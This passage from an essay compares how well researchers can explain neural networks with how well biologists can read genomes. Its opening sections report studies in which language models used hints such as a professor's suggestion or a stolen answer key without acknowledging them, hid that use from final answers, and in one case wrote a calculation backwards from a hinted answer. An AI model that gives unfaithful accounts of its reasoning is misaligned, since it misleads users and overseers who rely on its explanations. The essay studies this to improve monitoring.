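| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, but these figures don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Young thinks the likely reasons for the higher score are more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possibly updates to the model. The score also depends on the judge, because a model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting that it followed it. Claude Sonnet 4, Young's main judge, counted 68.3% of the cases for Qwen3.5-27B as acknowledgements, while a second procedure, which began by searching for key phrases, counted 98.9%.

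Most users read only the final answer, where acknowledgements are much rarer. Young searched for words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

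Companies often hide the chains of thought of their newest models, so outsiders have to rely on the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested 12 models in October, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking each to end its answer with a statement of what it had relied on. When the user had suggested an answer, this statement could be checked against the answer the model gave without the suggestion. Some replies mentioned the suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without saying whether it had made a difference. The paper reports that training models on these comparisons improves their statements.

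### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test is too strict. A chain of thought compresses an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs, so it must leave things out, but what remains may still be true. They tested three small models for which the hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced those explanations with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model. In those cases, the explanation had influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

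They also asked each question many times. With the hint about a professor, Google's gemma-3-4b-it had about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that its omissions are sometimes selective. But the other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But someone who is refused a loan gets one explanation, and if it leaves out the deciding factor, it misleads them even if every sentence is true.

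Some explanations also contain false statements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem that Lindsey's team gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with a cosine of 0.8 and a result of 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

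Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Many researchers assume that chains of thought are faithful. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 217 relied on them as an account of how a model worked, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI. An AI model classified the papers, so these counts are approximate. Barez and colleagues still think chains of thought are useful for communication and for monitoring models, as long as people check them by other means.

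Looking inside the model is one way to check whether its written reasoning is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations while it wrote its reasoning, translated them into related words, and trained a detector on the result. The detector averaged about 75% at telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning in Qwen3, while an AI judge that read only the text averaged about 58%. Guessing would score 50%. So the activations contain evidence that the text lacks, but a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time couldn't settle a dispute over any one decision.

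### Why a model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9

Transluce's work on why a language model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 is one of the clearest cases of researchers looking past a model's own account to find the cause of a particular answer. If someone asked a model of the time to justify that claim, it would give more reasons why 9.11 was larger, with no hint that associations with the Bible had contributed to the mistake.

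Transluce could look elsewhere because it had labels for every neuron in the model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced these labels with another AI of about the same size, as described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The researchers looked especially at activity on the word "bigger" and found the neurons for the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. Suppressing those neurons corrected the answer.

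Suppressing the neurons tested whether they helped cause the mistake, which neither a saliency map nor the model's own explanation does. The result shows that they contributed to it. It is weaker evidence that the model was treating the numbers as verses, because each neuron's label only summarizes the text that activates it. A stronger test would also suppress equally active neurons with unrelated labels, to see whether that corrected the answer too.

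Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration because he had never seen anyone find a specific influence inside a language model and remove it to correct an error. But in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call the demonstration "one foot further up a thousand-foot mountain". They argue that knowing roughly what millions of neurons respond to is different from knowing everything about what even one of them means. They also expect the task to keep getting harder, because each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last.

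## How much of a genome biologists can read

The comparison between neural networks and genomes depends on how well biologists can read a genome, and "reading" one can mean at least four things:

- *Sequencing* it means finding the order of its letters.
- *Annotating* it means marking which stretches do something, and saying what.
- *Predicting* means forecasting what a change in the letters will do.
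- *Explaining* means saying how the letters bring that effect about.

The human genome is almost fully sequenced. The Human Genome Project announced its sequence in 2003 with about 8% of the letters missing, mostly in long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't piece together. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled in the rest in 2022, except for the Y chromosome, which it completed in 2023.

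Annotation is much patchier. Biologists have a fairly stable list of about 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, but nothing comparable for the stretches of DNA that control those genes. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, the genome biologist Wendy Bickmore calls it embarrassing that nobody knows where all of these stretches are or which genes they control. Biologists can predict and explain far more about some genes than about others.

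### Insulin, an easy case

Insulin is a protein that lowers blood sugar after a meal. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Part of the human insulin gene, INS, reads:

| DNA | TTT | GTG | AAC | CAA | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acid | phenylalanine | valine | asparagine | glutamine | histidine |

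These are the first five amino acids in one of insulin's two chains. Almost all living things use the same table of triplets, which biologists had worked out by the mid-1960s, so anyone can do this translation by hand.

To make insulin, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. It cuts out two stretches, called introns, and joins the remaining stretches, called exons. The result is the template for a chain of 110 amino acids. The cell removes 24 amino acids from one end, which directed the chain into the right compartment, and later cuts another 35 out of the middle. The remaining 51 make up insulin, which consists of two linked chains. When insulin attaches to muscle and fat cells, they move more glucose transporters to their surface and take in sugar from the blood.

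Biologists understand this well enough to use it. In 1978, researchers got bacteria to make human insulin from DNA they had built in a laboratory, and many people with diabetes now inject insulin made by microbes.

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that reviewed the science writer Philip Ball's 2023 book *How Life Works*, treats insulin as an exception because one gene codes for one protein with one main job. Even so, the triplets in the table above don't show which cells make insulin. Nearly every cell in the body carries INS, but only certain cells in the pancreas make much insulin.

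### Wnt, a hard case

Geneticists named the fruit fly gene *wingless* after a mutation that left flies without wings. In 1982 Roel Nusse and Harold Varmus found a gene in mice that contributed to breast tumours, and called it *Int1*. A few years later, researchers realised that *wingless* and *Int1* were versions of the same gene. Biologists combined the names into Wnt, and have since found 19 Wnt genes in humans.

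Mice without *Int1* lack much of the midbrain and cerebellum, while people with two damaged copies of the gene have brittle bones. Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects many traits. In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that the best general description he can give of the Wnt genes is that they help pass chemical signals from the outside of a cell to the inside.

Biologists know quite a lot about how Wnt proteins affect cells. In the best-studied pathway, a cell constantly destroys a protein called beta-catenin. When a Wnt protein attaches to the cell's surface, the destruction stops. Beta-catenin builds up, enters the nucleus and helps to switch on other genes. Which genes it switches on depends on what other proteins are in the nucleus and which parts of the DNA they can reach. The same signal can therefore make one cell divide and another develop into bone. So the question "What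 does this gene do?" has a precise answer only for a particular kind of cell at a particular time.

The tumours show how much a gene's effect depends on the cells in which it is active. A virus had inserted its own DNA near *Int1* and switched the gene on in breast cells, where it is normally off. The Wnt protein was usually unchanged, so a biologist who compared only the gene's protein-coding letters in tumours and healthy tissue would usually have found nothing wrong.

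### When cells use their genes

Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins. Skin cells and brain cells have essentially the same genes, but differ because they use different genes from that set. Gene regulation, the control of which genes a cell uses, depends on some unknown but probably substantial part of the other 98%.

Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and help start or stop the copying of a gene into RNA. In bacteria, a transcription factor often attaches to one kind of site. Human transcription factors are less selective and tend to work in groups. The same factor can switch a gene on in one type of cell and off in another, depending on its partners.

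Many of them gather on stretches of DNA called enhancers, which boost the activity of genes. Humans have hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. A gene may respond to many enhancers, and each enhancer may affect several genes. Some enhancers lie millions of letters away from the gene they control, with other genes in between. A protein complex called cohesin pulls DNA into loops that bring distant stretches together, but what happens next is less clear, Quanta Magazine reports. The proteins seem to form a loose, short-lived cluster. Even two skin cells are never in quite the same state.

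How DNA is packed also affects which genes a cell uses, since transcription factors can't easily reach tightly packed stretches. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging alter the packing, and cells copy these marks when they divide, so two cells with identical DNA sequences can behave differently because of their histories. After copying a gene into RNA, a cell may join the exons in different combinations to make different proteins, or use small RNA molecules to destroy the copy before making any protein from it.

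*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in one kind of leukaemia. A mutation adds two letters about 7,500 letters away from a gene called TAL1, completing a site to which the transcription factor MYB can attach. This creates a new enhancer, which raises the activity of TAL1 and so promotes the cancer. The mutation alters no protein, and presumably does little in cells that don't contain MYB. Researchers could explain it because they already knew what MYB's sites look like and had experiments on the right cells. They have neither for most variants outside genes, and more than 98% of the genetic variants found in people lie outside the protein-coding stretches.

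### Twelve thousand variants for height

Many traits also depend on a large number of variants. Height is the best-studied example, because it is easy to measure and depends heavily on genes. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data on 5.4 million people and about 1.4 million places in the genome where people often differ by a single letter. For each place, they tested whether people with one letter tended to be taller than people with the other.

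Running this many tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce tens of thousands of false links. Geneticists therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than 5 times in 100 million, which lowers the expected number of false links to about 0.07. After allowing for overlaps between neighbouring variants, the team had 12,111 left.

To predict someone's height, geneticists add up the effects:

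score = sum over all variants of (number of copies, 0, 1 or 2) × (effect of each copy)

The individual effects are mostly tiny. One of the variants that the team singled out adds about 2 millimetres per copy in people of mainly African ancestry, and practically nothing in people of European ancestry. Together they do much better, though only for some people:

| Predictor | Share of variation in height explained |
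|---|---|
| 12,111 variants, European ancestry | about 40% |
| 12,111 variants, African ancestry | about 10% |
| Average height of the two parents, European ancestry | 44% |
| Parents' heights combined with a similar genetic score, European ancestry | 54% |

Suppose that men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, so about two-thirds of men are within 7 cm of the average. If the score explains 40% of the variance, the standard deviation among men with the same score would still be 7 × √(1 − 0.4), or about 5.4 cm. Measuring both parents predicts a person's height about as well as reading 12,111 places in the genome.

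Progress has been slow. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, the 180 variants known in 2010 explained about 10% of the variation in height, while studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for about 80%. Rare variants, which the 2022 study mostly left out, probably account for part of the gap. The 80% figure applies only to people living in broadly similar conditions. South Korean women grew about 20 cm taller on average over the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

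People inherit DNA in long pieces, so a variant with no effect on growth can still predict height if it usually comes with a nearby variant that does have one. Yengo and colleagues estimate that differences between populations in these pairings, and in how common the variants are, explain up to 84% of the score's loss of accuracy for people of African ancestry. Many of the 12,111 variants are therefore markers, and the score predicts height fairly well even though nobody has identified the letters they stand in for or worked out how those letters affect growth.

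The variants on the map do cluster near genes whose mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. The densest cluster has 25 separate signals near ACAN, a gene for a protein in cartilage. Studies of about 250,000 people had already found the same broad groups of genes, and adding millions more people hardly changed them. So biologists know roughly what kinds of processes affect height, but they can't explain most of the individual variants.

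Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed a reason for this in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017). In their omnigenic model, a trait has some core genes that affect it directly. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral and affect the trait only by influencing the core genes through long chains of regulation. Each peripheral gene has a small effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the inherited variation. If this is right, many of the variants for height have no explanation that is specifically about height. One might slightly change the amount of a general-purpose protein in growing bone, which changes a second protein, and so on until the effect reaches a growth gene.

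The height study gives this model mixed support. The variants it found fall into 7,209 regions, which make up about 21% of the genome and account for nearly all of the effect of common variants. That counts against the idea that a large enough study would implicate every part of the genome. But 7,209 regions is far more than we would expect if height depended on a short list of growth genes, and the study didn't test whether most of them work through a small set of core genes. Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that there is no clear way to decide which genes are core, which makes the model hard to test.

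### A cell with 473 genes

Perhaps biologists could fully explain a genome smaller than the human one. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a test case when they tried to strip a bacterium down to the genes it needs to live and grow in the laboratory (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, 2016).

Researchers first designed a genome mostly from what biologists already knew about bacteria, but the cell didn't live. They then disrupted genes at random to see which mattered, and found many that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well. After three rounds of design and testing, they had a living cell with 473 genes and 531,000 letters of DNA, a smaller genome than that of any free-growing cell known in nature.

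They could not say what 149 of the 473 genes did. For 70 of these they knew the general type of protein, such as one that moves something across the cell's outer membrane, but not what it moved. For the other 79 they had no idea. Disrupting genes had shown which ones the cell needed, but not why it needed them.

Antczak, Michaelis and Wass have since used computer methods to assign functions to 66 of the 149 genes, which leaves 83 (*Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, 2019). Many of those 66 functions are predictions based on resemblance to other proteins, so the number is higher if experimental evidence is required. Some genes that biologists don't fully understand are also important for normal cell division. The minimal cells grew into odd shapes and sizes, and in 2021 Pelletier and colleagues made them divide normally again by restoring seven genes,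 five of them without a precisely known function, that the 2016 team had removed.

Even in a genome about 6,000 times smaller than the human one, biologists could not explain dozens of genes, although they had the complete sequence and had chosen almost every gene in it.

### What AlphaGenome and Evo 2 can predict

Because people find genomes so hard to read, many biologists now use neural networks to read them. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue and where the cell will join the gene's exons. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the model's predictions for the sequence with and without it. There are three possible single-letter changes at each of three billion positions, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) lists predictions for all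 nine billion.

The model matched or beat the best existing ones in 25 of 26 tests of such predictions. Several of these used variants known to change the activity of a nearby gene:

| Test | AlphaGenome | Borzoi, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling variants that raise activity from those that lower it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects | 0.49 | 0.39 |
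| Share of variants found, when 90% of the predicted directions are right | 41% | 19% |

The correlation of 0.49 makes the model look better at judging the size of an effect than it is. On one set of 17,675 variants, Avsec and colleagues got a correlation of 0.50 when they counted both the direction and the size of each effect, but only 0.10 when they ignored direction. The model is fairly good at predicting whether a variant will raise or lower a gene's activity, but over that whole set it was poor at telling large effects from small ones.

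AlphaGenome also does poorly with enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their genes, and with differences between cell types. The team had not tested it on individual people's complete genomes, which such models are known to handle poorly. It doesn't predict traits like height, because these depend on development and environment as well as on what happens at one gene.

A second version, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, deals with part of this. Researchers can specify the type of cell, or supply measurements of gene activity from a cell the model has never seen. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that it finds twice as many of the variants that alter gene activity in particular cell types, at a setting where 90% of the variants it picks out are correct. The new model also learned from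 over 100 million individual human cells, which partly addresses Bickmore's main complaint that the first version lacked data on the body's many cell types and how they change during development.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, works more like a chatbot. It has 40 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter in genomes from every branch of life, about 9 trillion letters, without being told which stretches were genes. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a change that greatly lowers the probability the model assigns to a sequence is often harmful. The developers reported in 2025 that Evo 2 could tell harmful from harmless mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 with over 90% accuracy. Some specialised models did better on single-letter changes within genes in general. Biologists still can't predict the effects of many kinds of change to a genome,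 according to the abstract of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

Such models can also write DNA. In Quanta Magazine's *The Poetry Fan Who Taught an LLM to Read and Write DNA*, Brian Hie, who led the work on the first Evo, describes testing 11 of its designs for a gene-editing system. One worked, which Hie considered a success because designers are usually lucky to get one working protein in 100. The same model wrote a million letters that resembled a bacterial genome but lacked many genes that a bacterium needs to live. Hie says no person could write even the gene-editing system from scratch. People can't tell at a glance whether a piece of DNA does anything or is random.

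### Have biologists learned anything from these models?

Researchers have tried to look inside genomic models to find out why a variant has its effect, often with the methods that others use on chatbots. So far they have mostly found things that biologists already knew. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, Basset, whose 300 pattern detectors picked out many known protein binding sites. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) reports finding binding sites for transcription factors in a much smaller model than Evo 2.

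These rediscoveries matter because nobody had given the models a list of binding sites, so the models must have learned some real biology. But the method favours familiar results, because researchers recognise a pattern by matching it to a database. A pattern that matches nothing could be a discovery or a quirk of the model. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes sparse autoencoders, describes them as an initial step and not yet a validated tool for biological discovery.

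Neural networks have produced a few new leads. Wang and colleagues cite P-NET, a network whose units stand for known genes and biological pathways, which picked out the gene MDM4 as a marker of advanced prostate cancer. The AlphaGenome team found another lead by changing the letters around the leukaemia mutation near TAL1 one at a time and recording how the model's predictions changed. The model correctly relied on the new site for MYB. It also relied on a second site nearby, which affected the predictions for TAL1 only when the mutation was present. Nobody knows what the second site does. An experiment could settle whether it matters in real cells or only in AlphaGenome's predictions.

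### Blueprint, program or neither

Ball thinks it is misleading to call the genome a blueprint or a program, as textbooks often do. In Hyperdimensional's summary of his book, the genome is no more a blueprint for an organism than a dictionary is for *David Copperfield*. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a nose in the way that part of an architect's drawing corresponds to part of a house. Ball writes that what a protein means for its cell is "literally absent from the sequence of the gene encoding it", because that meaning changes with the state of the cell. About a quarter of the proteins in human cells have no fixed shape, which lets them attach to many different partners. Ball prefers to think of the genome as something like a database that cells consult.

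Quanta Magazine similarly argues that the genome isn't a program, because it doesn't predictably produce the same outcome in every situation. It responds to signals from outside the cell and to its own current state.

But ordinary computer programs do that too, and the scientists who first described the genome as a program had this kind of response in mind. In 1961 the geneticist François Jacob and the biochemist Jacques Monod explained how a gut bacterium controls the enzymes it uses to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. When there is no lactose, a protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, a substance made from it pulls the protein off, and the cell starts making the enzymes. In effect, the bacterium follows the instruction "if there is lactose, make the enzymes". Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains "a co-ordinated program of protein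 synthesis" as well as the means of controlling it.

This approach has also worked for an animal embryo. In 2012 Isabelle Peter, Emmanuel Faure and Eric Davidson wrote the known rules for about 50 genes in sea urchin embryos as logical statements and had a computer apply them hour by hour. The results matched nearly all the observed patterns of gene activity over the first 30 hours of development, as well as the effects of several experiments that disrupted the genes.

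In 2007, as part of the work that led to the minimal cell, researchers at the Venter Institute put the complete genome of one species of bacterium into cells of another. The descendants of those cells had the traits of the species that supplied the DNA, which is further evidence that a genome is more than a dictionary.

But the transplant needed a living cell from a closely related species, since DNA on its own does nothing. The sea urchin model also required information about how the egg's contents were distributed at the start and which cells touched each other later. Ball is therefore right that nobody could work out an organism from its sequence alone. The defenders of the program view are right that, given a suitable starting cell, people can sometimes write down the rules and calculate what happens next. People have done this for a bacterium's response to milk sugar and for a day or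 so of a sea urchin's life, but not for a human embryo. Bickmore is optimistic that people can understand the human genome too, and says researchers are converging on a common framework even though they may not know the details.

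## Where the comparison between networks and genomes holds and fails

Biologists can read nearly every letter of the human genome but explain only parts of it, and researchers are in much the same position with the weights of a large network. The genome and the weights are both long codes that are copied with very few errors. Blind optimisation produced both, meaning that the process kept whatever worked, without a plan or any pressure to make the result understandable to a reader.

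A copied file of network weights normally has no errors, while a child's DNA contains several dozen changes that neither parent had, and evolution depends on such changes. Gradient descent is also more directed than evolution, because it calculates which way to move every weight. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes evolution as a slow and inefficient optimiser that succeeded by working on huge numbers of organisms in parallel for hundreds of millions of years. These differences weaken the comparison only slightly, because neither process favours a readable result.

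It is harder to say what in a network corresponds to the genome. It could be the weights, the training code, or a short code that generates the weights, and the choice changes what the comparison implies.

### The weights as genome

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a network's weights to a genome. Every copy of a model has the same weights, much as nearly every cell in a body has the same DNA. One weight can affect many behaviours, and one behaviour can depend on many weights, as with genes and traits such as height.

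But cells use a genome to build a body before the body does anything. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) gives the example of a developing limb, which at first contains only the cells that will become bone and the inner layer of skin. The other tissues form around these cells in response to their signals. Weights don't build anything; in the lamp network, the weight of −2 multiplies neuron B's output as soon as someone flips a switch. Connections between brain cells act similarly, since their strength determines how much one cell's activity affects the next.

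Weights also resemble a brain's connections in that both get much of their content from experience. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that people are born knowing about balloons, and argue that most of the information in a working model likewise comes from the world. If they are right, a trained network is more like an adult brain than like the DNA in a fertilised egg.

### The training code as genome

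Like a genome, training code is short and produces something much more complicated than itself. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats a general description of an algorithm as the genetic specification and everything after it, including training, as development. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar distinction. They note that the papers on AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, give the architecture and learning rule in a few equations but only refer to the data. They compare the equations to nature and the trained weights to nurture.

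This reverses the original argument. People understand the training code very well because they wrote it, so under this mapping they can read the AI's genome but are baffled by the grown organism.

In this mapping, the code also determines less than a genome does. An acorn becomes an oak wherever it grows, but the same training code can produce a translator or a model that writes Python, depending on the text used for training. A spider can spin a web soon after birth, so its genome must somehow specify how, while ordinary training code doesn't specify any skill like that.

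Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who worked on Shuvaev's study, concludes that AI has no genome and would benefit from one. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, he compares a genome to CliffsNotes, the study guides that reduce a novel to its plot and themes. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights, but that is more like inheriting a finished brain than the instructions for growing one.

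### A small network that writes a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues started from a problem in biology when they built a genome for a neural network. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons, and a list of its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem, because its genome could hold about 2,000 copies of the list of connections between its 302 neurons.

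So the human genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether short rules could also specify a network that does something difficult.

They used a large "p-network" (for phenotype) to perform a task and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) to write its weights. For recognising handwritten digits, the method went like this:

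1. Give each neuron in the p-network a label of ten binary digits. The labels loosely imitate the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets.
2. Train the p-network briefly on its task.
3. Train the g-network to take the labels of any two neurons and return the weight between them.
4. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximations, and return to step 2.

The researchers repeated the cycle 500 times. The p-network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 800 neurons in its middle layer, so the g-network had to produce 627,200 weights for that layer alone. They then tested the generated p-network without training it further.

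| Task | Weights in p-network | Compression | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photos of ten kinds of thing | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on digits fell to that level, so the g-network had learned how to arrange the weights as well as a suitable mix of values. The generated network still played the video game BeamRider very well at about 3,500-fold compression.

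This shows that a short code can specify a working skill, but the human genome would have to compress far more, by a factor of at least 100,000. The method also differs from how organisms evolve, because what the p-network learns goes straight into the g-network, as though a blacksmith's children inherited the parent's muscles. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say the g-network isn't a realistic model of how brains develop.

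### Is the shorter code easier to read?

Compression did make some networks more orderly. In the digit network, the generated weights detected general patterns such as stripes, while ordinary weights were more like templates for particular digits. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained a simulated animal to run. With ordinary training, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks compressed about fivefold learned only conventional ways of moving. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that an error that persists under such compression probably reflects something about the task rather than a quirk of training.

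Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a similar effect in networks that have to remember long strings of 0s and 1s. Each network is a chain of identical modules. With direct training, the connections between one pair of modules were unrelated to those between the next pair. When a g-network generated the connections, they were very similar all along the chain, so someone who worked out one set would already know a lot about the others.

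But a g-network is also a neural network. The smallest one for digits has 613 weights, and ARC's researchers couldn't fully explain a network with 432. So a person can learn very little from a code even when it is a thousand times shorter than the weights it produces, and DNA has the same problem.

Some knowledge may not compress well either. *Improving HybrID* tested genomes with two parts, one that generates weights in a pattern and one that lists individual corrections. As the problem became less regular, the corrections became more irregular, while the patterned part changed little. A language model would presumably need a very long list of corrections, because much of what it learns is arbitrary facts.

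In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reverse the comparison by proposing that the genome is like a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. In their scheme, evolution does the compressing and development does the rebuilding. This would help explain why most traits depend on many genes. But it is only a proposed description of genomes, and biologists would still have to work out what the compressed quantities are.

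### Comparing sizes

Each DNA letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store. Three billion letters come to six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 85 times as much.

| Code | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Genome of the minimal cell with 473 genes | 130 kilobytes |
| Genome of *C. elegans* | 25 megabytes |
| Human genome | 750 megabytes |
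| Weights of Qwen3-32B | 64 gigabytes |
| List of connections in the human cortex | at least 125 terabytes |

The network is not necessarily 85 times harder to understand than the genome. If its weights correspond to a brain's connections, it should be compared with a brain, which is about 2,000 times larger. Raw sizes also overstate how much there is to learn. Lillicrap and Kording call the information in human DNA hugely redundant, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

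The difficulty of explaining a network or genome also doesn't track its size very closely. The minimal cell's genome would fit in an email attachment, yet biologists still don't know what dozens of its genes do. Nanda's team explained most of a network with 227,000 weights, while ARC got stuck trying to explain one more than 500 times smaller.

### Who has the easier job?

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They can remove a neuron or edit a single connection with a few lines of code. Different laboratories can study the same network, while every animal has different neurons. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have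 only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain.

Geneticists already have some of these advantages, since they can sequence DNA, edit it and send colleagues animals from the same inbred strain. But they have to wait for an edited organism to grow, and nobody can record everything its cells do. Its surroundings also affect it in ways that its DNA doesn't record. Network researchers can hold constant everything that affects an answer, including any random numbers used to pick the words, and run the network again.

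*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) reports that Olah, in a talk that year at the neuroscience conference Cosyne, argued that if people can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The writer, a neuroscientist, largely agreed. But a system can be easy to inspect and still hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains might be simpler to explain than networks in some respects, for example if they are strongly modular, with separate parts for separate jobs.

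Biologists have landmarks that network researchers mostly lack. The substantia nigra, a brain region that helps to control movement, is in much the same place in everyone, and other mammals have one too. Genes also evolve from copies of other working genes, so learning about one gene often helps biologists understand its relatives. Biologists can purify a protein, work out its shape and test it in a dish, whereas a neuron in a network has no shape and does nothing useful by itself.

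Biologists also have the advantage of being able to compare species. If a stretch of DNA is nearly the same in mice and humans, mutations there have probably been harmful, so biologists can guess that it matters before they know what it does. Comparing separately trained networks is less reliable because they can solve the same problem in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Further training can also change parts of a network that researchers have already worked out, since according to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, a push in a new direction affects the whole network.

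Developers can save a network's weights at every stage of training, and can restart training from different random numbers. Biologists have fossils and living relatives, but they can't rerun the history of life.

### Do biologists know more?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that "Biologists know more about biology than interpretability researchers know about AI", even though biologists can't read out the position of every atom. They say the same of neuroscientists, who can't record every neuron. They admit that these fields are much older and have had far more money, but they think the gap also suggests that interpretability is hard.

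Whether the claim is true depends on what kind of knowledge it refers to. Network researchers understand their basic machinery better than biologists understand theirs. They know exactly how every multiplication works, while biologists are still trying to establish what enhancers do when they reach a gene.

Biologists are no longer clearly ahead of neural network researchers in labelling parts. About 18% of the minimal cell's genes had no assigned function in 2019, even after computer predictions. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained. These figures measure different things, and a rough label for a neuron may be easier to produce than a function for a gene. Still, the claim that biologists are ahead would have been easier to defend in 2023, when most neurons had no convincing label.

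Biologists are clearly ahead of AI researchers in explaining how parts work together to do something people care about. They can follow insulin from its gene to a drop in blood sugar, and they know how a heart pumps and a kidney filters. The best explanations of commercial language models cover much less, such as how one model worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Neither field can explain the most complicated behaviour. Nobody can explain a person's choice of words from their DNA, or how a chatbot composes a whole letter from its weights.

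So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the middle level, where a doctor or an engineer would look for a fault, but it is much less clear that this shows networks to be harder to understand. Genetics goes back to Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas in the 1860s, while researchers have studied the insides of modern neural networks for little more than a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that in early 2025 interpretability received about 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. With differences that large, nobody can tell how much of the gap in understanding comes from the networks themselves.

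### A circuit with disconnected parts

The policy writer Dean Ball expects networks to remain partly inscrutable for a more general reason. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he argues that searching a vast range of possibilities for whatever works tends to produce things that people can't explain. The scientist Stephen Wolfram, whom Ball quotes, thinks that forcing machine learning to be understandable would probably prevent its successes.

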